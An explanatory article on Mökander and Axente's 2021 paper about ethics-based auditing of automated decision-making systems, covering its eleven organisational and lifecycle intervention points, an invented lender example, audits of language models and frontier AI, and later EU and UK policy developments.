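# Mökander and Axente on ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making

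## The paper, its authors and what it means by an ethics-based audit

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a procedure for checking whether an organisation and its decision-making software keep to a stated set of ethical principles. It takes its basic form from financial auditing. An auditor outside the normal chain of command examines what the organisation does, compares it with the principles and documents the result. Interest in the idea grew around 2020. By then many governments, companies and research institutes had published ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence, but the industry had few tools for turning them into something an outsider could check.

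Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems*, ask where in an organisation, and when in the life of a piece of software, an ethics-based audit can change what the software does. They argue that an audit has to reach well beyond the code, into areas such as staff training, pay incentives and the monitoring of a running system, and they name eleven points at which it can do so. They also make eight recommendations for how governments can help, including common reporting formats and an independent body to oversee the audits. The article argues from existing literature and does not propose its own audit procedure or report a trial of one.

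### Publication, authors and interests

The journal *AI & Society* published the article online on 27 October 2021 and then in volume 38 (2023), pages 153–171. A preprint followed the online version in November 2021. Jakob Mökander was then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. Maria Axente gave her affiliation as the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, a cross-party group in the UK Parliament. The preprint specifies that she sat on the group's advisory board.

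According to the notes at the end of the journal version, Mökander conceived the article, carried out the analysis and wrote the first draft, while Axente validated the work and reviewed and edited the text. The declared interests listed there are a fellowship funded by Google EU, which supported Mökander's research, and Axente's job at "a professional services company that helps clients manage technology-related risks".

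That company was evidently PwC. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), reproduces a letter of March 2022 that Axente signed as "Responsible AI and AI for Good Lead, PwC". The article lists PwC, alongside EY, KPMG and Deloitte, among the firms developing ways to verify clients' claims about their systems. Axente therefore worked for a firm that stood to gain if governments encouraged companies to buy audits, and the title page shows only the parliamentary role. Even so, the article does not read as a sales pitch. It warns that large technology companies may take an interest in auditing tools partly to obtain weaker standards.

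### Which systems the audit is for

Mökander and Axente define an automated decision-making system (ADMS) as an autonomous, self-learning system that gathers and processes data to make qualitative judgements with little or no human intervention. Typical uses are medical diagnosis and issuing loans and credit cards. They use "AI system" interchangeably with ADMS and include systems regardless of the underlying technique, so a decision tree and a deep neural network can both qualify. They focus on autonomy, adaptability and scalability, the features that give rise to both the benefits and the ethical problems.

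Read strictly, this definition would exclude the many tools that only make recommendations and leave the final decision to a person, though Mökander and Axente plainly want to include them. They concede later in the article that autonomy and the ability to learn are matters of degree, and that organisations can find it hard to tell which of their systems to audit. In the thesis, Mökander uses looser wording that covers systems that "make or inform decisions".

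A second difficulty is deciding where the system ends. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, counts the whole environment surrounding a system's use as part of the system. Mökander, Morley and colleagues adopted that definition in an earlier article, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems: Nature, Scope, and Limitations* (July 2021). The October article limits the ADMS to its technical parts, which are a decision-making model, the algorithms that turn the model into code, and the methods for acquiring and processing data. The ADMS sits within a sociotechnical system of people and organisations, together with their tools, infrastructure and processes. The narrower definition makes the argument easier to state, because one can now say that a fault lies outside the ADMS, in a badly specified task or a skewed bonus scheme, where an audit of the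 software alone would miss it.

Hiring is the clearest example of why such systems need scrutiny of their own. Applications were once read by many recruiters at many companies, each with their own prejudices and sense of what was fair. A single system may now screen the applicants of all those companies. Mökander notes that it will be more consistent than the recruiters were, but any bias it has will affect everyone it screens. Amazon's recruitment tool is a known case. It had learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing words associated with women. Amazon scrapped the tool and maintained that its recruiters had never relied on it alone. A human recruiter can also stop over an odd case and reconsider what the rule is for, whereas software applies whatever interpretation its designers built in. Most of the ethical thinking therefore has to happen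 while people are still designing the system, which is why Mökander and Axente look for points of intervention across the whole life of an ADMS.

### What makes an audit ethics-based

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a governance mechanism that helps an organisation put its ethical commitments into practice. It is a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with a predefined set of principles. The entity can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. Mökander and colleagues chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because "ethical" might suggest an audit conducted ethically, or the ethical use of AI by auditors. They also distinguish EBA from publishing a code of conduct, which sets a standard without showing that anyone meets it, and from certification, in which a third party issues a document attesting to some status.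 An organisation may audit itself for purely internal purposes, without any certification.

Any coherent and justifiable set of principles can serve as the standard. Mökander and Axente use the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. They say they chose these principles for convenience and do not claim they are better than others. A good audit result therefore means that the organisation has kept to its chosen principles, but does not establish whether it chose them well.

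The July article found that existing frameworks had converged on roughly the same procedure, which the Information Accountability Foundation, a research body, had set out in eight steps:

1. State what the ADMS is for.
2. Settle on checkable criteria for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved.
4. Assess the effects on individuals, communities and the environment.
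5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the reduced risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
7. Document the results and the considerations behind them.
8. Review all of this periodically.

The organisation's management remains responsible for the system. The auditor verifies what the organisation says about its processes and products, and ensures there is enough documentation to answer a public authority or a decision-subject, a person about whom the system makes or informs a decision. The auditor should also prompt developers and managers to think about ethical questions they might otherwise skip, but they decide what to do with the information.

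Independence is essential to ethics-based auditing, but Mökander's view of what it requires has become stricter. In 2021 Mökander accepted audits by an in-house team, provided it worked outside the regular chain of command. By 2023 he had concluded that independent third parties should carry out the audits, because they have expertise that many companies lack, are less prone to confirmation bias than in-house experts, and answer to regulators who can withdraw their licences.

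### Kinds of audit

Mökander and Axente distinguish three kinds of audit. For example, if a tool screens job applicants, a functionality audit examines the rationale behind its decisions, including what it is supposed to select for and why. A code audit reviews its source code. An impact audit investigates the effects of its outputs, how severe they are and how often they occur, for instance by comparing how many men and women it passes to the next round.

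None of these is sufficient alone. Some software packages explain a model's prediction by calculating how much each input contributed to it. Mökander and colleagues point out that such a package can show the weight of a feature the designers included deliberately, but may not reveal that a protected characteristic such as sex has entered through a proxy, another input that correlates with it. Examining the system's effects might catch this. Impact auditing is also useful for self-learning systems, which may behave differently a year after the audit. The October article therefore states that at least some continuous monitoring is necessary.

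Audits also differ in method. In compliance assurance, the auditor compares a system with an existing set of standards. In risk assurance, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works. EBA can take either form, as long as the organisation undertakes it voluntarily and aims at values that go beyond what the law demands. The terms are a little confusing because the authors also call EBA a "post-compliance" mechanism, meaning that it concerns what an organisation should do once it already obeys the law. An auditor can therefore perform compliance assurance, against a company's own ethical code, as part of a post-compliance audit.

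Audits also serve different people. Regulators use them to see whether a system is legal, companies to control risks to their reputation, and customers, investors or civil rights groups to decide how to deal with a company. Mökander and Axente chose to design EBA around the company's purpose, which explains much of the article, including its preference for cooperation between auditor and audited. This choice also distinguishes their proposal from that of Sandvig and colleagues, who suggested in 2014 that outsiders test internet platforms for discrimination.

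### Soft yet formal

The paper uses two distinctions to classify ethics-based auditing. The first is between hard and soft governance. Hard governance consists of legally binding obligations that are precise and enforced, such as the ban on general-purpose social scoring in the EU's AI Act, which was still a Commission proposal in October 2021. Soft governance covers non-binding guidelines and incentives, such as the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines*. The line between the two is not entirely clean. The authors also count taxes as soft, although a tax is as legally binding as a ban, presumably because people remain free to do what is taxed.

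The other distinction is between formal and informal governance. Formal mechanisms are those an organisation officially states and communicates, such as a budget or the criteria for a bonus. Informal governance works through shared values, beliefs and traditions, such as a team's habit of speaking up when something looks wrong. Every hard mechanism is formal by definition, but many formal mechanisms are soft. EBA is both formal and soft because it has a stated procedure and leaves a written record, but no law requires it. Mökander and Axente include enforcement in their definition of "formal", which doesn't fit a voluntary audit well. The definition in the preprint of the July article by Mökander and colleagues fits better because it requires only that the organisation state, document and communicate the mechanism.

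The first of two arguments for this placement comes from the political theory of public reason. Democratic citizens have a right to scrutinise political power, and by analogy decision-subjects should have a right to scrutinise the systems that decide about them, which requires documented justifications. The analogy is a good reason for making audits formal, but it is hard to reconcile with making them soft. A company can decline a voluntary audit or keep the report to itself, and then the decision-subject has no right at all. Mökander and Axente attach the conditions that the auditor be independent and the results be published, but a voluntary mechanism cannot impose them.

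The argument from business ethics is more convincing. How an organisation behaves depends on its processes, roles, incentives and policies, and its managers already have a duty to work towards its objectives and values. An audit that works through these existing structures can influence the software without adding a new layer of control. The argument assumes that the organisation wants to keep its commitments, but it doesn't rely on a right that someone would have to enforce.

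But a formal audit might improve the paperwork without changing behaviour much. The article itself cites research from 1995 which found that informal controls are often the dominant influence when people in organisations resolve ethical issues. Mökander and Axente reply that governance works best when many mechanisms support the same goal, and that an audit reinforces cultural norms about acceptable conduct. This seems right for a company whose culture already favours ethical conduct. They hold out little hope for others, remarking that a fundamentally unethical organisation would not be capable of building ethical systems.

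### Its place in the Oxford series

Mökander and Axente present their article as the second in a series. In the July article Mökander and colleagues had explained what EBA is and proposed seven criteria for doing it well. An audit should be:

- holistic, treating the ADMS as part of its social setting;
- traceable, with assigned responsibilities and documented decisions;
- accountable, linking unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions;
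- strategic, bringing policies and incentives into line with values;
- dialectic, a constructive exchange between auditor and audited;
- continuous, following the system's effects over time;
- a driver of redesign, feeding its findings into the next version.

Mökander and Axente doubted that any audit would satisfy all seven at once, and they listed many constraints. Some are conceptual. The literature contains more than six definitions of fairness, several of them incompatible, and auditing provides no way to choose between them. Others are technical, since a test in controlled conditions can show only part of how a system will behave in use. The economic and social constraints include costs that may fall hardest on small companies, and cheating, as when Volkswagen installed software that manipulated exhaust emissions during tests. Access is one of the institutional constraints, because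 an auditor who does not know which people belong to a protected group cannot establish whether a system treats that group worse.

The October article treats these limits as known and discusses how organisations can carry out audits despite them. Later papers covered narrower questions. In 2022 Mökander, Axente and two colleagues analysed the role of auditing in the proposed EU AI Act, and Mökander and Luciano Floridi, his doctoral supervisor, reported a case study of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. Two more papers followed in 2023, one on classifying systems to decide which to audit and the other on a three-layered audit for large language models.

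Mökander based his 2023 thesis on five of these articles, with a chapter for each: the July 2021 article, the AstraZeneca study, the AI Act paper, the classification paper and the paper on language models. The thesis lists the article on intervention points in its bibliography but does not use it as a chapter, so the AI Act chapter is the only one based on an article Axente co-wrote.

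## Where in an organisation and a system's life an audit can intervene

### Why auditing the code is not enough

Mökander and Axente start with the decision a system has to make. A hospital checking a patient for skin cancer and a social media platform choosing what to show a user need different data and judge success differently. Accuracy may matter most in the diagnosis, while data protection may limit how closely the platform can tailor its content. The task largely determines what counts as a good outcome before anyone writes code, so an auditor has to look at the organisation that set the task.

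People inside the organisation make the choices, but they are influenced by its structure, culture and incentives, and by the software, which makes some actions easier or cheaper than others. The people, the organisation and the software also affect each other through feedback. Suppose a lender's model turns down most applicants from one district. People there may stop applying, leaving the lender with less data about them when it trains the next version. Such effects can be out of proportion to their cause and can change over time, so an auditor cannot work out a system's impact from its design alone. People also rely on feedback to notice and correct mistakes.

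Mökander and Axente cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the finding that most serious errors and accidents come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The task description may be wrong, or nobody may have said what to test, but the most common flaw is incompleteness. The code then does exactly what the specification demands, so a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The usual reaction when something goes wrong is nevertheless to look for the faulty component and repair it, which Dave Lauer called the "fallacy of the broken part" in 2020.

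Leveson's book dates from 2011 and deals with engineered systems that mostly ran conventional software. Mökander and Axente apply its finding to ADMS without further evidence, and the proportions may well differ for systems that learn much of their behaviour from data. Their conclusion that no purely technical solution can guarantee ethical behaviour still holds, because it requires only that some serious failures begin outside the software. The stronger claim that an audit of the code alone would miss most causes is less certain but still plausible, because reading the code may not reveal flawed training data, which is another cause of failure.

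### The eleven intervention points

If failures can begin anywhere in the sociotechnical system, an auditor needs to know where to look. The table lists the eleven intervention points that Mökander and Axente propose, with questions adapted from the slightly fuller version in their preprint. They do not sort the points by type in their own table, but most clearly concern either the organisation or the software lifecycle.

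| | Intervention point | Where it belongs | What the audit should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value and vision statements | Organisation | Does the organisation publish them, and how does the system's behaviour reflect them? |
| 2 | Principles and codes of conduct | Organisation | How do they become practical guidance for staff? |
| 3 | Ethics boards and review committees | Organisation | How can people escalate an issue, manage a conflict between values and set a precedent? |
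| 4 | Stakeholder consultation | Organisation | What effect do people think the system has on decision-subjects and their environment? |
| 5 | Education and training | Organisation | Does training cover ethics, and what tools do employees have for ethical analysis? |
| 6 | Performance criteria and incentives | Organisation | What behaviour do the rewards encourage, and do they support the stated values? |
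| 7 | Reporting channels | Organisation | Can staff report problems in a way that helps the organisation learn and avoids a culture of blame? |
| 8 | Product development | Software lifecycle | Which trade-offs did the designers make, and why? What are the risks of intended and unintended uses? |
| 9 | Deployment and redesign | Software lifecycle | Did the organisation pilot the system, and how do monitoring and consultation inform its redesign? |
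| 10 | Periodic audits | Both | Do regular audits cover the ethical behaviour of the organisation and the system? How does the organisation document and communicate its decisions? |
| 11 | Monitoring of outputs | Software lifecycle | What raises an alert or intervenes when outputs leave a set tolerance range? |

Seven of the eleven points concern the organisation, and an engineer testing the software would probably not examine any of them. The division is not strict. Stakeholder consultation, for example, also appears under redesign, because complaints from decision-subjects are useful only if they reach the people who build the next version.

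Mökander and Axente say that any such list would be incomplete, because all the activities in a sociotechnical system are connected with each other and with how the software behaves. They also say that the right questions, and how much documentation is enough, depend on the context, and they offer no audit procedure. The table therefore gives an auditor topics to raise but no standard for judging the answers, and it does not rank the points for a company that can examine only three or four. Mökander and Axente come closest to giving an order in their conclusion, where they suggest that organisations add ethics to the periodic audits they already perform, supplement these with continuous monitoring, and then communicate the results inside and outside the organisation.

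### How an audit could change behaviour

Mökander and Axente explain in detail how an audit would work at three of these points. One is the code of conduct, which does little by itself. They cite a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which reading a professional code of ethics did not observably change software developers' decisions. An audit gives the code a formal role, because someone must have an answer on file when the auditor asks how a principle affected a particular release, and managers can hold that person accountable for it. Mökander and Axente add that rules work best when an organisation applies them openly and consistently, with support from senior executives. An auditor can only check whether that support exists.

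Pay and promotion are harder to deal with. If a company rewards developers for behaviour that conflicts with its stated values, there is little reason to expect their software to reflect those values. An outside auditor can compare the incentives with the stated values and report a mismatch. Mökander and Axente also expect the audit to affect staff directly, because people are most likely to obey a norm when they think they would be identified for breaking it. This would only work if the audit records who decided what, which a report criticising the bonus scheme would not do.

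Continuous monitoring works through two kinds of feedback. Social feedback comes from decision-subjects, who need a way to ask questions and appeal, and it gives the system's owner an opportunity to explain the decision. Technical feedback helps engineers establish whether a problem comes from the data, the design or the way people use the results. An organisation needs both because a monitoring program can detect patterns across thousands of cases that a rejected applicant, who knows only about one, cannot see, but it may miss an error that nobody thought to measure. Findings from both should influence the next version of the system.

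### An invented example: the lender's approval gap

In this invented example, a lender uses an ADMS to approve personal loans and has decided that approval rates for two groups of applicants may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. In one quarter, the system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A (60%) and 510 of 1,000 from group B (51%). The monitoring software alerts the risk team to the 9-point gap. To stay within the limit with group A's rate unchanged, the lender would have had to approve at least 550 people from group B, 40 more than it did.

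The auditor first recalculates these figures from the lender's records. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the two samples are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying difference runs from about 4.7 to 13.3 points. Because this range includes values just under 5, the auditor also asks whether the limit applies to each quarter's observed rates or to the long-run difference. The lender never specified this, which is itself a small requirement flaw.

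From there the auditor works backwards:

- **Data.** The model learned from ten years of past loans, a period when few people from group B applied, and it predicts their repayment less accurately.
- **Design choices.** The code has no bugs. Management had told the developers to minimise losses from unpaid loans, and the specification did not mention the 5-point limit, which the risk team added after launch. The developers had tested a version with a smaller gap and slightly higher losses, but dropped it without recording why.
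- **Staff bonuses.** These depended on keeping losses low, so nobody on the team stood to gain from reopening the question.
- **Ethics board.** An analyst had noticed the gap months earlier. The board reviewed only new products and had no procedure for concerns about a running system.

The auditor documents this chain and reports that the bonus scheme conflicts with the lender's published commitment to fair access. The auditor also raises the questions the developers skipped, such as how much more loss the lender would accept for a smaller gap, but leaves management to answer them. Management can suspend the model, send borderline applications to staff, or collect better data and retrain, and it has to decide whether to reconsider applicants the system has already rejected. Only management can change the bonuses or give the ethics board authority over systems already in use.

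Management might also conclude that the gap reflects real differences in applicants' ability to repay, and keep the model. The auditor would then record management's reasons and assess whether they are consistent with the lender's own principles. The audit cannot show that the lender was right to measure fairness by approval rates. The lender would also need legal advice, because the gap could amount to unlawful discrimination, and a voluntary audit cannot determine whether it does.

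### Whether an audit adds a layer of governance

According to Mökander and Axente, ethics-based auditing need not add layers of governance, because many of the intervention points already exist. The audit should "inform, formalise, assess, and interlink" them. The example supports this up to a point, since the lender already had a monitoring program, a bonus scheme and an ethics board, but they were not connected.

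But connecting these structures takes new work, because someone has to record design decisions, check the alerts and pay the auditor. A start-up with twelve employees may have no ethics board or reporting channel and would have to create them first. Later in the article, Mökander and Axente describe self-governance through mechanisms like EBA as a valuable additional "layer of governance", a phrase they borrow from other researchers. This is compatible with their earlier claim if that claim is about hierarchy within the company and the later one is about what voluntary measures add to the law. Read that way, the earlier claim is reasonable for a large company that already has most of the structures, though it does not mean that an audit is cheap or leaves the organisation unchanged.

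### Whether one auditor can both prompt and verify

In the example, the auditor prompted management to think about a trade-off and verified the lender's figures. Mökander and Axente want one independent auditor to do both. This creates a risk that financial auditors call self-review. If an auditor's questions lead the lender to adopt a new limit, and the same auditor returns a year later to assess it, criticising the limit would also mean criticising the auditor's earlier work.

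Mökander and Axente reply that auditing presupposes operational independence, meaning that the auditor works outside the regular chain of command. This reduces the risk of collusion and makes it easier to establish who was responsible for a failure. Management remains responsible for any changes, so auditors never assess decisions that were formally their own.

Operational independence protects the auditor from a manager's orders, but it does little about self-review or about an outside auditor who hopes the client will renew the contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for audits of the most capable AI systems. They consider internal audit units not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, and they want audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. But they do not reject cooperation. In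 penetration testing, where specialists try to break into a client's computers, testers search aggressively for weaknesses and still work with the client to repair them.

The two roles seem compatible as long as the auditor only asks questions. An auditor can ask who chose the 5-point limit and why, and later check whether the lender kept to it. An auditor who recommends a particular limit has become a consultant, and someone else should verify the result. Mökander and Axente do not distinguish between asking and recommending, and an auditor who follows their advice to work with the client could easily move from one to the other.

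### Audits of language models

The lender knew what its system was for, but large language models have no such fixed task. They learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, and developers can adapt them to anything from spell-checking to medical diagnosis. Usually one company trains the model and many others build products on it. If the lender used one to assess loan applications, it would know little about how the model was trained, and the model's developer would not know it was being used for that task.

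*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier kinds of audit cannot provide enough assurance about these models, because a functionality audit needs a specific purpose to examine and an impact audit needs effects to observe. It therefore proposes audits on three levels.

A *governance audit* examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews its procedures and quality management, documents how the model was made, and maps who is responsible for what. This largely overlaps with the organisational points in the 2021 table. It also requires the most access, including to facilities, internal documents and staff.

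A *model audit* takes place after initial training and before release. Since the auditor cannot know every future use, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing characteristics likely to carry over into many products, such as performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. One test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on 38 subjects and gives a percentage score. Mökander and colleagues caution that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

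An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, such as the lender's. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the developer's intended uses, and then assesses its effects before and after launch. This usually requires less access, because much of the evidence comes from the product's inputs and outputs.

Each audit informs the others. The model audit documents the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product's designers accounted for them. Records of how the product performs go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for using them. The 2021 argument about feedback now applies across several companies, and no single management can make these connections.

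This probably explains why the proposal is stricter than the one from 2021. Mökander and colleagues want external auditors on all three levels, and they would require every developer of such models to undergo governance and model audits. They still want auditors and developers to collaborate, but concede that this raises reasonable doubts about independence. They also leave open who should do the auditing. Private firms have an incentive to innovate but depend on good relations with their clients, which increases the risk of collusion. A government agency could be more uniform and independent, but with longer delays.

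Auditing practice still fell short of this proposal when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Developers took part voluntarily, and most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Evaluators mainly tested models at a single point in time and paid comparatively little attention to how companies managed risk. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version with fewer safeguards is not. This error resembles the fallacy of the broken part, and their remedy, auditing the whole company, is similar too.

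They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the audit involves | Rough cost | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Possible, with early pilots completed |
| 2 | Months of work with internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
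| 3 | Several years of oversight with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. Their proposal does not cover companies that only use someone else's model, so the lender would still need a separate application audit.

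Outside audits have since become part of a voluntary agreement between the US government and the largest developers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Companies commonly hire their own auditors in finance, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this has caused recurring problems there and elsewhere. They had called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies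 they audit.

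## The eight recommendations to governments and what has happened since

The White House agreement is voluntary, as was every audit that Mökander and Axente had in mind in 2021. They still ended their article with eight recommendations to governments, because they thought that how well an industry regulates itself depends partly on guidance and support from policymakers.

### Why a voluntary practice needs government help

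Companies have their own reasons to pay for an ethics-based audit. It can reduce their legal and financial risks, and they can advertise a good result, much as food companies use nutritional labels to advertise healthy products. But the company bears the whole cost and may receive only part of the benefit. Suppose an audit costs a lender £200,000 and saves it £120,000 in complaints and lawsuits, while applicants whom the old system would have wrongly rejected gain £150,000. The benefits total £270,000, more than the audit costs, but the lender loses £80,000. Mökander and Axente expect adoption to be slow wherever companies think an audit would cost them more than they would gain from it.

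Mökander and Axente also favour trying to influence the conduct that leads to harm, rather than waiting to punish the company, when it is difficult to hold anyone responsible afterwards. This is a good reason for auditing, but it supports compulsory audits as much as voluntary ones. Their case for voluntary audits is that the technology changes quickly and that some lawful decisions still deserve scrutiny. They concede that this case holds only if companies can be kept from using self-governance to delay legislation.

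### The room left by the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, six months before the article appeared. The draft banned some uses of AI and placed two main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Before selling such a system, a provider had to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, the provider had to monitor and document the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

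Mökander and Axente class both duties as hard governance, because the law compels them, and then look for where voluntary measures could still play a part. Article 69 of the draft Act encouraged providers of systems that were not high-risk to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, and an auditor could verify that the providers followed these codes. Providers of high-risk systems might also promise more than the Act required, to protect their reputation or to appeal to particular customers.

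They developed this reading with Luciano Floridi and the EU law scholar Federico Casolari in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), published online in *Minds and Machines* that November and in an issue the following year. They interpreted the draft as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, though the draft used other names for it. National authorities would approve outside organisations, which the Act calls notified bodies, to do some of the assessments, but most providers of high-risk systems would check their own. The authors listed seven points that needed amendment or clarification. Above all, they wanted legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around the internal checks. They also criticised the lack of safeguards for voluntary codes.

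The final Act of 2024 kept the codes and moved them to Article 95. A recital included in *Chapter X*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these provisions, encourages providers of lower-risk systems to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Article 95 also provides for codes covering any AI system, with clear objectives and indicators to measure whether a company meets them. These codes can draw on the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, the same principles that Mökander and Axente used. An auditor would therefore have a published standard and indicators to check, but the article does not require companies to hire an auditor.

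The boundary between legal duties and voluntary audits has since moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. The amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys, will apply from 2 August 2028.

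This matters for the lender in the earlier example because the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the lender operates in the EU and commissions an audit against the high-risk requirements in early 2027, the audit is voluntary. Those requirements will be law for any system it launches after 2 December 2027, so an audit of that system will count as post-compliance only if it tests against stricter requirements.

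### Working definitions and conflicts between values

The first recommendation is that regulators provide working definitions or risk classifications of automated decision-making systems (ADMS), to help companies decide which systems to audit. Similar software can pose different risks in different uses. Mökander and Axente cite a draft OECD classification as a start.

The EU's AI Act now legally defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, including recommendations and decisions. This wording comes from Springlex's *Article 95 Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements*, an edition of the Act that inserts definitions into the text. The Act thus clearly covers a tool that advises a loan officer, whereas the 2021 definition of an ADMS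 left this uncertain. The definition does not require the software to keep learning.

A company cannot tell from such a broad definition where to begin, so the Act sorts systems by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, distinguishes prohibited systems, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and systems with minimal or no risk, which the Act does not regulate. These categories are of limited help to an ethics-based auditor, because many of the systems for which a voluntary audit would add most are in the unregulated group, and the Act does not rank them.

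Mökander and Axente's second recommendation concerns conflicts between values, such as accuracy and privacy, or between definitions of fairness. They regard the choice between competing interpretations of a principle as political, but want companies to remain free to make justifiable trade-offs within the law, with regulators advising on how to set priorities in different situations. That advice would have to be fairly specific to be useful. But if a regulator told lenders which definition of fairness to prefer, it would be settling much of the political question itself, and lenders might treat its guidance as a rule.

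The UK government's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded over £500,000 for new ways to audit systems for bias, according to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Four teams worked on healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education, and their solutions are publicly available. Such tools may show a lender what it would give up by choosing one definition of fairness over another, but the lender still has to decide which definition to use.

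### Common measures and shared knowledge

The third recommendation is for standard metrics and reporting formats, so that people can compare systems. The invented lender approved 60% of one group and 51% of the other. It could report a gap of 9 percentage points, while a competitor with identical results could report that the second group's approval rate was 85% of the first group's. Few customers would realise that the two figures describe the same outcome. Mökander and Axente would let companies choose their own audit procedures but have regulators support common measures. As an example of progress, they cited a 2020 audit framework from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

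Standards have arrived slowly. The European Parliament recounts that the Commission asked two European standards organisations in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. One harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

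ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is closer to what Mökander and Axente wanted, because companies adopt it voluntarily. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. Certification therefore covers several of the organisational intervention points, but it does not establish that a particular loan model treats applicants fairly.

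Measuring what a system does is harder to standardise. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, notes that users need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply elsewhere. Britain's National Physical Laboratory was still collecting evidence until 9 October 2026 on which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should address first. Standards could also adopt the wrong measures. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

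Fourth, Mökander and Axente ask governments to help companies share what they learn, through platforms for code and data and forums for discussing good practice. Knowledge of past failures could prevent new ones, but it tends to stay in the company where the failure happened. The draft AI Act provided for sharing incident information only for high-risk systems, while Mökander and Axente wanted voluntary exchange about all kinds of systems.

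Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. The UK government found that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need even from their own clients, who worry about trade secrets and security. A company that withholds training data from an auditor it is paying is unlikely to describe its failures to competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which may help auditors. These are protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without taking away a copy. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation came closer to the recommendation itself in February 2025, when it began pairing assurance firms with companies that use generative AI so that their experience could inform common testing norms.

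### An independent body to oversee the audits

Mökander and Axente's fifth and most ambitious recommendation is to create an independent body that authorises the organisations carrying out ethics-based audits or issuing ethics-based certificates. The body would mainly inspect and approve audit processes. It would not necessarily approve the design of systems, which Tutt had proposed in 2016 as a task for a regulator. They propose this body because, although they want many approaches to auditing to coexist, they warn that a procedure is only as good as the institution behind it. They also advise governments not to let ultimate responsibility for enforcing the law pass from courts to private firms.

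If a firm wanted to audit lenders, the body might examine how the firm samples loan decisions, what records it demands and how it keeps its staff independent of clients. To address self-review, the body could forbid the firm to verify changes it had itself recommended. Once authorised, the firm could audit the lender, and the body could later inspect the firm's work. The body would not decide whether the 5-point limit on the approval gap was right or whether the model should stay in use.

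This division makes the job manageable because there are far fewer auditors than systems. It also limits what approval means, since a company with a weak code of conduct can still pass an authorised audit.

Mökander and Axente say the model is not new. They compare it with the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency that they say follows a similar logic to protect consumers, build trust and make supervisors' practices more alike. The comparison works in one respect, because EIOPA mostly coordinates the national authorities that supervise insurers day to day, so it too is one step removed from the companies.

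But insurers need a licence, which a supervisor can withdraw. A company can choose not to undergo ethics-based auditing, and an auditor who fails to get authorisation could sell the same service under another name unless a law reserved the title. EIOPA is therefore better evidence for two-level oversight under binding law than for such oversight of a voluntary practice.

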